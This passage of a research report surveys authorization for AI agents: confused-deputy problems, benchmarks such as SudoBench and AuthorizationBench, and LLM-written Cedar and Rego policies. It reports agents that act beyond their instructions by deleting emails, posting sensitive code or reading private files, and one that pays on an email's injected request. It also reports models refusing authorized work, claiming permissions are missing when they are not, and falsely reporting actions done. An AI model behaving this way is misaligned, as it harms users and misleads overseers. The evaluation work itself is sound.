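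Astra surprisingly scored higher with restricted reads than without, a result that depends more than any other on which tasks were selected. On the 35 tasks that every model ran under identical settings, the order reversed, and Astra passed 40.7% of the pairs with restricted reads and 70.6% of those without. It also did better without restricted reads in the controlled experiment, where it refused no authorized work. Neon's weakness with restricted reads is better supported, since it did much worse with them in all three comparisons.

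## Whose authority an agent is using

An agent can establish that a task requires a certain record and still have no right to open that record, because the person who set the task may lack that right. In the earlier example, Dana asks the firm's agent for the average salary. Whether the agent may open the payroll file depends on whether it is using its own authority or hers.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

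Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

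Customers could have the compiler send debugging information to a file of their choice. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the whole directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to the directory might want it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. A reviewer of that change could have foreseen the problem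 only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer to write debugging output and from Tymshare to write statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

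*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. A confused deputy occurs when

- a user lacks a certain privilege,
- the deputy has it,
- the user sends the deputy a request, and
- the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence.

Taken literally, this covers too much. Tymshare wanted the compiler to update the statistics file every time a customer ran it, even though customers had no right to change that file. A deputy needs some powers that its users lack, and the problem arises when it uses those powers for a user's purposes.

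### One account for many people

An agent that serves a whole company through one account with broad permissions is in the same position as the compiler. The software that controls access to the payroll file receives a request from the agent's account, and nothing in the request shows whether Ines or Dana asked the question.

Cloud providers already deal with a version of this problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes it as an entity without permission getting a more privileged one to act for it. In AWS's example, a company called Example Corp monitors spending for many AWS customers and has access to all their accounts. One customer might try to get Example Corp to look into another customer's account. To prevent this, each customer can require Example Corp to present an identifier assigned to that customer when it asks for access.

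A correctly written ordinary program attaches the right identifier every time. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) gives two reasons why a language model is less dependable. It can make different choices given the same input, and it receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it can follow text in a document instead of the user's instructions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows such a failure through several systems. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without specifying that it was only supposed to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify which agent is calling, but not whether the request came from the user or from an email.

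When agents work together, one can use another's authority even without a malicious document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends a request to an agent that has it. The second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

### What the account can do, what the person may do, and what the agent was asked to do

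An agent that knows exactly who is asking can still make a mistake by doing more than that person asked. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, where the software will not stop an action, from organizational delegation, where someone has assigned the work. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has made an unauthorized change, even if their account allows it.

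An agent's delegated scope is the part of its technical permissions that it was assigned to use. Delegated scope and technical permissions differ in every large organization, and Kanchi argues that this is not a misconfiguration. Organizations attach permissions to roles, which change slowly, and nobody rewrites the access policy for each support ticket, even though assignments can change every hour.

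Let T be the requests that the agent's account can make successfully, U the requests that the person it is working for may make, and G the requests that its assignment covers. An action that the agent takes for that person should lie in

T ∩ U ∩ G.

Ordinary access control on the agent's account checks only T. The invented firm's agent can read and write everything, so T never stops it, but U and G rule out some of what it might do:

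| What happens | In T? | In U? | In G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek asks the agent to correct a customer's phone number, and it does | yes | yes | yes |
| Dana asks it to correct the number, and it does | yes | no | yes |
| Marek asks it to list duplicate customer records, and it deletes them | yes | yes | no |

Dana may read customer records but not change them, so in her case the agent is a confused deputy. She assigned the work, but she can't give the agent a permission she doesn't have. Marek could have deleted the duplicates himself, but he asked only for a list. The agent at Meta made a similar mistake. The engineer had asked it only to analyze the question, but it posted its answer without the engineer's approval.

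### The same request with different authority behind it

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested in *SUDOBENCH* whether models can work out when they have the authority to act. They first read the code of four open-source systems in the OpenClaw family, which connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a reliable identifier for the sender of a message or a list of what that person was allowed to do. IronClaw kept an identifier for each user but dropped it before the message reached the model. OpenClaw's security policy describes the system as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, so the omission matters most when several people share an agent.

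The benchmark, SudoBench, is set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff and two clients. It has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both halves of a pair contain the same prompt, the same document if there is one, and the same requested action. One field changes, and with it the right answer. There are 45 pairs of each kind:

- In the confused deputy pairs, the person asking changes. One of them has permission for the action and the other doesn't.
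- In the source pairs, the user tells the agent to complete the action items in a document, and the document's author changes. For example, a memo that asks the agent to forward a client's contact list comes either from the firm's head of strategy or from an outsider whose identity the system could not verify.
- In the scope pairs, a verified colleague wrote the document, and the list of permissions for the session changes.

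A model passes a pair only if it carries out the authorized request and doesn't carry out the unauthorized one. As in DeputyBench, blanket compliance and blanket refusal therefore earn nothing. A program does the scoring from the actions the model tries to take. Ten models went through the benchmark in April and May 2026, with different amounts of information about authority. This table shows how the pairs turned out, as percentages of all pairs:

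| Information given to the model | Both halves right | Carried out both requests | Carried out neither | Carried out only the unauthorized one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| Verified source of each document | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| List of permissions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

The 5.8% reflects chance rather than skill. Without the extra information, the model gets the same input in both halves, so it can pass only by happening to answer differently each time. The 55.2% in that row is more useful because it measures how often the models went ahead in both cases when they could not tell who had authority.

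Each kind of information helped most where it was enough to determine the answer. The list of permissions raised the pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8% on confused deputy pairs and from 6.2% to 50.2% on scope pairs. Labels naming the source raised it from 6.2% to 49.6% on source pairs. Labels alone made no significant difference on the other two kinds of pairs, where knowing who wrote a document doesn't determine what the agent may do.

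With both kinds of information, the models correctly held back on 86% of unauthorized requests, up from 40%. They completed 63% of authorized requests, compared with 61% when they had no information, so almost all of the improvement came from holding back on unauthorized requests.

### Authorized work that the models didn't do

Siu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a program blocked every unauthorized action. The model would then pass every pair in which it carried out the authorized request, but the pass rate would rise only from 49.3% to 62.9%. Such a program cannot help when the agent never attempts an authorized action. In every condition, the models failed 37% to 39% of the authorized requests.

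The models behaved differently from one another, which the averages don't show. The table gives results for seven of them. The middle column is also the share of pairs each model would pass if a program blocked all unauthorized actions.

| Model | Authorized requests completed, no information | Authorized requests completed, both kinds | Pairs passed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 71% | 64% |
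| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 60% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 71% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 82% | 79% | 17% |

Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorized requests even with full information, which gave it the lowest pass rate of the ten models. If unauthorized actions were reliably blocked, it would have the highest. GPT-5.4 avoided nearly every unauthorized action but did only a third of the work it should have done. An organization choosing between them would need to know whether anything other than the model would check permissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from full information, which nearly doubled the authorized work it completed.

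To find out why models failed authorized requests, Siu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 500 of the failures from the three conditions with some information. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, saying something like "this is HR data", and gave no reason related to authorization. In another 12%, it claimed that a permission or verification was missing when it wasn't. A third of the failures had other causes, such as confusion about the task or a request for clarification, and the remaining third were unclear, partly because the classifier received at most 250 characters of each reply.

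Giving models more information changed why they failed more than how often they failed. Refusals over sensitivity made up 27% of the failures when models had only source labels and 18% when they had both kinds of information. Between the same two conditions, false claims of missing authorization rose from 4% to 15%. A model with a list of permissions had less reason to rely on a general sense of what is private, but it could misread the list.

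The topic of the files also seems to have mattered more than where they were going. On confused deputy pairs with full information, models took neither action in 41% of the pairs about personnel files but in only 21% of those where data would leave the firm, although sending files outside is usually riskier. This fits the result from the mock company, where GPT-4o protected salaries almost perfectly and departments badly, even though the same rule covered both. In SudoBench, this sensitivity to topic instead keeps the head of strategy from getting work done on files she is entitled to use.

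The benchmark's design caused some of the failures. The test software didn't carry out any actions, so a model that tried to read a file before sending it often got an error or a placeholder, and a sensible assistant might stop there. With full information, 15% of the failures on authorized requests came from runs that hit a limit of five turns. Excluding those runs raises the completion rate from 62.9% to 66.7%. The figure of 37% to 39% is therefore an upper bound on deliberate refusals.

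There are errors in the other direction too. The scoring counts any unauthorized request that the model didn't carry out as a success, even if the model falsely reported doing so. These false reports were most common when the model had only source labels. When it had enough information to determine the answer, it cited the lack of authority in about 90% of its refusals.

The correct answers on source pairs also depend on the assumption that a verified colleague may give the agent work through a document. In a firm where only the user may give it work, the agent should refuse both halves of each pair. The confused deputy pairs don't depend on this assumption.

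A second set of 45 pairs, set in a hospital, gave similar results. When given the relevant information, models passed 39% of the confused deputy pairs, 57% of the source pairs and 64% of the scope pairs, but they still did neither action in 35% to 42% of pairs. Stronger models released since then still refuse or put off some authorized work, as GPT 6.2 Astra did with 32% of it in DeputyBench.

### Doing more than the user asked

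SudoBench tests whether an action is authorized, but not what an agent adds on its own initiative. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with a user, Emily, who asks her agent which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted some promotional emails. She has lost nothing of value, but she had asked for suggestions and the agent made the decisions itself.

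Zhang and colleagues based their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instruction. They describe each case with an "authorization contract", which has three parts: the instruction, the results that would count as completing it, and the specific actions that would go beyond it. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it breaks the contract by also using the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

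The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent. In every task, the agent is technically able to take the forbidden action but doesn't need to. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. It approves proposals that fit the assignment and refuses the others.

Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program.

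| Model | Exceeded authorization, low effort | Exceeded authorization, high effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat more careful and Claude Sonnet 5 somewhat less careful. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included a forbidden action. Some agents exceeded their authority without finishing the task. When a user asked for a sales target that was in the agent's workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

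Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm made no statistically significant difference to how often agents exceeded their authorization. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it would not. Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction, led to more overstepping than malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a company that tests its agents only against attackers would miss much of this overstepping.

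Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and put some pressure to overstep into each, so their data don't support applying their estimate to everyday use. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. Even for these tasks, the true rate could be higher, because the scoring counts only the actions listed in the contract and misses anything else the agent did without permission. Performance also varied between runs. When agents ran 30 of the tasks three times each, they completed 75.7% of runs within their authorization, but did so in all three runs for only 63.6% of agent-task combinations.

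Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, and the simulated user was always available and knew where the boundary lay. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent first made contact after its first forbidden action, too late for the user to prevent it.

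Even a careful reader can be unsure what an instruction covers. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, but the user's agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the language model that scored the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that automatic permission checkers make better decisions when users explicitly state in their request what the agent may change.

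### Newer models that kept to their assignment

Kanchi measured how agents behave when the assignment is unambiguous. Two agents running on the same model each received a written record of what they were responsible for, either a software release or a security incident. Their accounts also let them act on each other's work. A program counted a violation when an agent changed something that belonged to the other. Reading the other agent's data didn't count, although it can be a violation under DeputyBench's rules.

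In one set of runs under identical conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each violated their assignment in nine out of ten runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had no violations in their ten. Across all the conditions in which Kanchi tested them, the newer models had no violations in 100 runs.

The larger total is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes a condition in which the older models also almost never overstepped. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. Opus 5.5 may have recognized that it was being tested, so the Sonnet 5.5 result is better evidence. Even so, the difference between zero and nine out of ten is too large to attribute to chance.

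The newer models' stated reasons are less reassuring than their record. About 88% of their refusals mentioned harm or fairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned who owned the work or what the assignment covered. In these tests, both considerations were reasons to refuse, because changing the other agent's work also set that agent back. In a case like Emily's, deleting a few promotional emails hurts nobody, and the only reason to leave them alone is that she didn't ask the agent to delete them. Kanchi's tests contain no such case, and the Claude model in AuthorizationBench was the earlier Sonnet 5.

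## Turning a written requirement into a policy

A mistake in a policy that an agent wrote has no visible effect until someone makes a request that the policy wrongly allows. An agent that goes beyond its assignment, by contrast, usually leaves evidence such as a deleted file or a sent message.

In this task, the model receives a requirement in ordinary language. It usually also receives a schema, which lists the kinds of users, resources and actions in an application and the facts recorded about them. It then writes a policy P in a language such as Cedar. The policy is valid if the software can read it and it refers only to things in the schema. It is correct if

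sem(P) = I,

where sem(P) is the permit set and I is the set of requests that the requirement's author meant to allow. Requests in sem(P) \ I are excess access, and requests in I \ sem(P) are legitimate work that the policy blocks. A validation program can test validity without knowing anything about I. Where the requirement leaves some requests open, several policies are acceptable, and researchers test against a floor and a ceiling instead of a single right answer.

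Early experiments showed that a model can write a valid policy that doesn't match the requirement. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 AWS policies from lists of requests to allow or deny. All 100 were valid, but on average they decided only 84% of the listed requests correctly. When GPT-4 worked from loose English descriptions of 47 policies, most of its versions allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied others that the originals allowed. Descriptions in a strict, SQL-like format gave much better results. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the wording of the requirement still strongly affects the results in tests of newer models.

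### An exception that lifts the wrong restriction

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a policy that looks right and isn't. Finance managers may make payments only in business hours, and only on approved invoices unless they are on the corporate network. A natural way to write this uses one rule for the normal case and another for the exception:

1. Allow a finance manager to pay an approved invoice in business hours.
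2. Allow a finance manager to pay from the corporate network.

Both rules are valid Cedar, and each resembles part of the requirement. But allow rules add up, so a condition in rule 1 does nothing to limit rule 2. This table shows what happens when a finance manager tries to pay:

| Business hours? | Corporate network? | Invoice approved? | Requirement | Two-rule policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes or no | allow | allow |
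| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes or no | deny | **allow** |
| no | no | yes or no | deny | deny |

A finance manager in the office at midnight can therefore pay any invoice, approved or not. Let F mean that the person is a finance manager, H that it is business hours, A that the invoice is approved, and N that the request comes from the corporate network. The requirement is

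F ∧ H ∧ (A ∨ N),

where ∨ means "or", while the two rules together allow

(F ∧ H ∧ A) ∨ (F ∧ N).

The excess is F ∧ N ∧ ¬H. An SMT solver checking whether the policy allows any payment outside business hours would return such a request as a counterexample.

The simplest correct policy is a single rule that allows a finance manager to pay during business hours if the invoice is approved or the request comes from the corporate network. Another correct policy keeps both original rules and adds a prohibition on all payments outside business hours. The prohibition overrides both rules, so this policy permits the same requests as the single rule.

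The mistake involves ambiguous English as well as logic. "Unless" could apply to the approval alone or to both restrictions, and someone who read it the second way would write exactly the two-rule policy. Zhou and colleagues say they clarified the requirement for the example printed in their paper. The printed version states that every payment outside business hours must be refused. A model given a less explicit sentence would have had to guess which reading was meant, and its guess would determine whether people could pay invoices at night.

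### Errors that recur

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four errors that a validator doesn't catch:

- **A missing deny rule.** The requirement forbids something, but the policy contains no active prohibition.
- **Lost conditions.** A phrase such as "for their team" disappears, so the rule covers everyone's records.
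- **A role in place of a person.** "The assigned nurse" becomes anyone with the role of nurse.
- **No default refusal.** The policy doesn't state what happens when no rule matches, and some systems may then let the request through.

They asked Claude, in an unspecified version, to translate access rules into Rego, the language of a widely used policy program called Open Policy Agent. They compared a single prompt with a method that splits the work into steps. For three kinds of requirement they counted how many policies contained the necessary rule or condition:

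| The requirement included | Policies | Right with a single prompt | Right with the step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Ownership, such as "their own records" | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A status, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

These samples show that the errors happen, but are too small to estimate how often an organization should expect them. Three out of eight, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy give no count for the nurse error. All 77 policies that the single prompt produced included a default refusal, probably because the prompt asked for one.

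The danger of a missing deny rule also depends on the system's default and its other policies. If a policy that should forbid nurses to change prescriptions contains no rules, a system that denies by default still refuses the change. But if another policy allows the change, nothing overrides that permission. Losing a condition or making a role too broad is worse in this respect, because either error grants access by itself.

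In an interview for SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta adds that models drop time limits, confuse one action with another and invent attributes that the organization's systems don't record. He gives no figures, and his own experiment found no invented attributes with either method.

### Splitting the translation into steps

In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's method, the model first breaks each sentence into a decision, a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose. For example, it splits "nurses may read prescriptions but not change them" into two rules. A program compares the parts with the organization's vocabulary, and the model uses them to write the policy in Rego. Other programs then look for errors and send the policy back to the model for up to three rounds of correction. One check looks for phrases such as "his or her own" and requires a matching ownership condition,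 and another looks for status words and requires a matching status condition.

The step-by-step method produced a correct policy for 50.3% of 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of that difference arose because the single prompt produced no code for 295 sentences, rather than from errors in meaning. On the 77 sentences for which both methods produced code, the step-by-step method was correct on 70 and the single prompt on 57.

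A policy counted as "correct" if it compiled, met style rules and passed tests that a program built from the model's own breakdown of the sentence. If the model misread the sentence at that stage, the policy could be wrong and still pass the tests. The perfect scores for ownership and status conditions are also unsurprising, since the method checks for the same conditions that the researchers then counted.

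In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have the model fill in a template that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. A conventional program then turns the template into a policy, so the model writes no policy code. While the model writes, a grammar restricts its output to templates the program will accept.

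In their tests on 714 sentences from software requirements, the grammar raised the share of usable outputs from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched a human annotator's rules only rose from 44.1% to 44.5%. An organization can therefore force a model to write valid policies without making it interpret requirements more accurately.

The low match rate partly reflects a poor measure, because an annotator may write "appointment detail" where the model writes "appointment details". Habib and colleagues therefore also judged whether each output preserved the meaning of its sentence. They had help from a language model and did not know which system had produced each output. They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful, but this includes outputs in which a name was somewhat too general, which could expose more data than intended in a live system. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problem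 of any kind.

To find the remaining errors, a program turned each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call compared that sentence with the original. This check flagged 10.5% of sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 unfaithful outputs. In an earlier experiment, structural tests alone did far worse, detecting only 11 of 120 permissions that the researchers had deliberately widened, for example from a patient's ID number to the patient's whole record.

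A correctly translated policy can still be enforced incorrectly. NIST's Policy Machine, the software Habib and colleagues used to enforce their policies, can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes". A simple export therefore granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times instead of only when their conditions held. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out such permissions, so the system refuses those requests unless the application itself checks the condition.

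### How often frontier models get the whole policy right

Zhou and colleagues tested models on complete requirements instead of single sentences. Their dataset, CedarInstruct, has 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains such as invoice approval. For each scenario, a program generated a list of rules, restrictions and exceptions, which GPT-5.5 turned into an English requirement. AutoCedar, which combines a model with a policy checker, then used this requirement to produce a schema, a set of checks and a policy that passed them. Most checks are ceilings or floors, and others require the policy to allow at least one request of a certain kind. The average scenario has between seven and eight checks.

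The held-out test set had 375 scenarios. A policy counted as correct only if it was valid and passed every check. Each model had one attempt and received the requirement and the schema but not the checks.

| Model | Valid | Correct | Correct, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
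| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 45.1% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 79.7% | 28.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% | 48.1% |

The two Qwen models have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, so both are small enough for a company to run itself. After training, the 9B model wrote a correct policy in 176 of the 375 cases, compared with 126 for Astra and 115 for Opus 5.

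Most of the incorrect policies were partly right. Opus 5 passed 73% of the checks in an average scenario, slightly more than Astra, although it got fewer whole policies right. Its errors usually gave too much access. It failed about 40% of the checks for excess access and 12% of the checks for blocked work, compared with 36% and 20% for Astra.

### What training and the solver's feedback added

In the first of two training stages, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 4,386 requirements paired with correct policies. This stage produced most of the improvement, raising the 9B model from 2.7% to 42.9%. Another round of the same training brought no improvement.

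The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and the training favors whatever succeeded. For each of 1,039 further requirements, the model wrote eight policies. A policy that passed every check earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the training then weighted policy k by

(rₖ − r̄) / s,

where rₖ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward of the eight, and s is their standard deviation. If all eight policies fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened for 39% of the groups, which were also the requirements that the model most needed to learn from. Reinforcement learning of this kind raised the 9B model's score only from 42.9% to 43.5%.

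The solver knows more than whether a policy failed. It can identify the check that the policy broke and often supply a request that the policy decided wrongly. The best of the six training methods, RAISE-OC, uses this information as follows:

1. When all eight attempts fail, a program selects up to four checks that tripped up the most attempts.
2. It turns each check into a hint with a short description and, where available, a counterexample.
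3. The model writes eight new policies, each with one of the hints in its prompt.
4. The training rewards those that pass every check, but adjusts the model as if it had seen no hint.

Step 4 matters because nobody will give the model hints when it is in use. For each small piece of text the model wrote, the training calculates the ratio

probability without the hint / probability with the hint.

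If the model would almost never have written that piece by itself, the ratio is close to zero and the piece has little effect on training. Training therefore concentrates on answers the model could already produce.

RAISE-OC brought the 9B model to 46.9%, which is 15 more correct policies out of 375 than fine-tuning alone. For the 27B model, the gain was only six policies. Zhou and colleagues trained each version once, so part of these gains could be due to chance. Two other methods used the same descriptions of failed checks in different ways and barely improved the results.

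Feedback helped much more when the model received it while working. After fine-tuning, the 9B model got 42.9% of policies right on the first attempt. With a second attempt, its score rose to 64.0% when it was shown the failed checks and counterexamples, and to 45.3% when it was told only that its policy had failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made the difference, and the comparison supports this.

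The comparison can't show why the content helped. One of the printed hints is that a finance manager must not be able to issue a payment outside business hours. This points out a flaw in the policy's logic, but it also settles what "unless" meant, so it would help just as much if a model had misread "unless" and reasoned perfectly from that reading.

### Misreading the requirement, or reading it differently

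The test results give some evidence that different readings of the requirements contribute to the errors. GPT-5.5 is older than Astra and wrote fewer valid policies, yet 46% of its valid policies were correct, compared with 34% of Astra's. GPT-5.5 also wrote the English requirements and supplied the model for AutoCedar, so its interpretation of an unclear phrase probably matches the one used in the checks. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues leave GPT-5.5 out of their comparisons. They also acknowledge that the trained models may have learned the interpretations of ambiguous requirements used in the test.

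Zhou and colleagues also wrote 1,408 scenarios for one invented organization with a fixed schema. The fine-tuned 9B model got 7.8% of the test cases right, and 58.2% when the prompt also contained the checks. After training on 1,024 of the organization's other cases, it reached 94.9% from the requirement and schema alone, on combinations of rules that were not in its training data. The model seems to have been able to write the policies once it had information about what this organization's requirements meant. The result is encouraging for the few firms that have a thousand verified examples.

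However, faulty checks are unlikely to explain most of the failures. In the AutoCedar study, Vatsa and colleagues compared 197 sets of system-written checks against correct policies from an independent source. Nineteen sets, or about one in ten, contradicted the correct policy. If CedarInstruct had a similar proportion, a perfect model would still score around 90%. The gap between 90% and 34% has to come from real mistakes and from requirements that more than one policy would satisfy, and the study doesn't separate the two.

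### Why other tests report higher scores

Two other results look much better than these. In the round-trip test by Vatsa and colleagues, described earlier, the best model rebuilt 93.7% of the AWS policies correctly. In the AutoCedar study, a model that wrote policies directly, without the checker's help, was right in 66.0%. The three tests differ in several ways:

| Test | What the model worked from | What counted as correct | Score |
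|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, Grok 3 | its own explanation of an existing policy | same permit set as the original | 93.7% |
| AutoCedar study, GPT-6-Luna | a requirement reworded from an exact specification, and a schema | same permit set as a policy compiled from that specification | 66.0% |
| RAISE, GPT-6 Astra | a requirement reworded from an exact specification, and a schema | passes every check that AutoCedar derived from the requirement | 33.6% |

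More lenient grading can't explain the higher scores. The round-trip and AutoCedar tests both required exactly the right permit set, while a test with a floor and a ceiling can accept several policies.

The 93.7% comes from an easier task than writing a policy from a manager's request. The model had just read the finished policy, so it could include every name, wildcard and exception in its explanation, whereas a manager has no finished policy to describe. The model also wrote the explanation in its own usual phrasing, so it was unlikely to misread it later. Most of the 587 test policies were altered copies of 41 originals, so a model that could handle one could often handle others based on the same original.

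The figure is also the best model's result, although the AutoCedar study cites it as the rate for reasoning models in general.

Another part of the round-trip test shows that comparing English explanations of policies reveals little about such errors. The researchers asked each model to explain the policy it had rebuilt, then measured how similar the new explanation was to the old one. All the reasoning models scored between 90.7% and 96.0%, including Claude, even though most of the policies Claude rebuilt had the wrong permit set.

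The gap between 66.0% and 33.6% is harder to explain. Both tests used requirements that a language model had reworded from a precise specification. In the AutoCedar study, a conventional program compiled the correct policy from that specification. In RAISE, a model had to interpret the English again to produce the checks, which could introduce further mistakes. The scenarios also differ, and no model took both tests, so the results can't show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the tests.

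Neither figure predicts performance on a real organization's documents. AutoCedar describes its test prose as more explicit than real requirements. It also tested GPT-6-Luna on three collections of real requirements, from which the model had to write both the schema and the policy. The model's policies correctly decided 43.1% of the test requests that its schemas could express. They were right on 58 of 64 requests for a course-registration system and a conference system, but on only 51 of 189 for a health-records system. The health-records schema used categories of resource and action that were too broad for the policy to make the necessary distinctions.

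### What a written requirement leaves out

Even a short requirement can be ambiguous about who gets access. In an example from the AutoCedar study, a musician shares an album with her band and adds, "The producer may also download any track." This probably means that the producer can download tracks without belonging to the band, but it could mean that only a band member who is the producer may do so. The policy depends on the word "also," which Vatsa and colleagues take as a sign of the first reading, as most people would.

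The round-trip researchers call their general conclusion the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". They argue that if a specification is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can compile it without a language model, and if it is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against. The first claim is too strong, because existing tools compile formal languages, and a model would still be useful to a manager who can state a rule completely in English but doesn't know Cedar. The second claim is more convincing. Checking cannot establish whether the firm wanted its finance managers to pay invoices at midnight, so someone at the firm has to answer that.

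Much of the information missing from a requirement may exist elsewhere in the organization. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models write policies for 228 real software projects from their code, comments and documentation. In one project, a bookstore application, the documentation states that publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code supplies the definition by setting each book's owner to the publisher's username. A comment elsewhere in the code adds that a publisher named Dante may also see a specific book that belongs to William.

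In a test on 12 projects that use Cedar, policies that a model wrote from the documentation alone agreed with 57.9% of the expected decisions, compared with 63.8% for code alone and 91.9% for all the material. Other models had derived the test requests and expected decisions from all the material. An agent given only a written requirement is in much the same position as the model that saw only the documentation.

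Across all 228 projects, nearly every policy was valid after the models corrected the errors reported by the policy language's validator. The policies matched the expected decisions on 98% to nearly 100% of requests for OpenFGA (which derives access from relationships such as ownership), 82% to 87% for Cedar, and 76% to 80% for Rego. These scores count single requests, so they are not comparable with the whole-policy scores above. The researchers also rechecked the expected decision whenever a policy disagreed with it, which tends to raise agreement. Human reviewers judged 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of the test cases correct.

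The human baseline is also low. In between 41% and 56% of the projects, the developers themselves had written a policy that failed the language's validator.

Using the code as evidence can copy its mistakes into the new policy. Mostofa and colleagues told the models to follow the code wherever it conflicted with the comments or documentation. This is sensible when the documentation is out of date, but if a programmer mistakenly left out a check, the code lets too many people in. A model following this instruction will then write that access into the policy as if it were intended.

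## Sending permission changes through a policy checker

A policy checker can't tell whether a model misread a manager's request, but it can compute what a proposed change would newly allow before the change takes effect. An organization can therefore put a fixed procedure between an agent's advice and the systems that store permissions:

1. Recognize that the advice would change somebody's permissions.
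2. Turn the advice into an exact edit.
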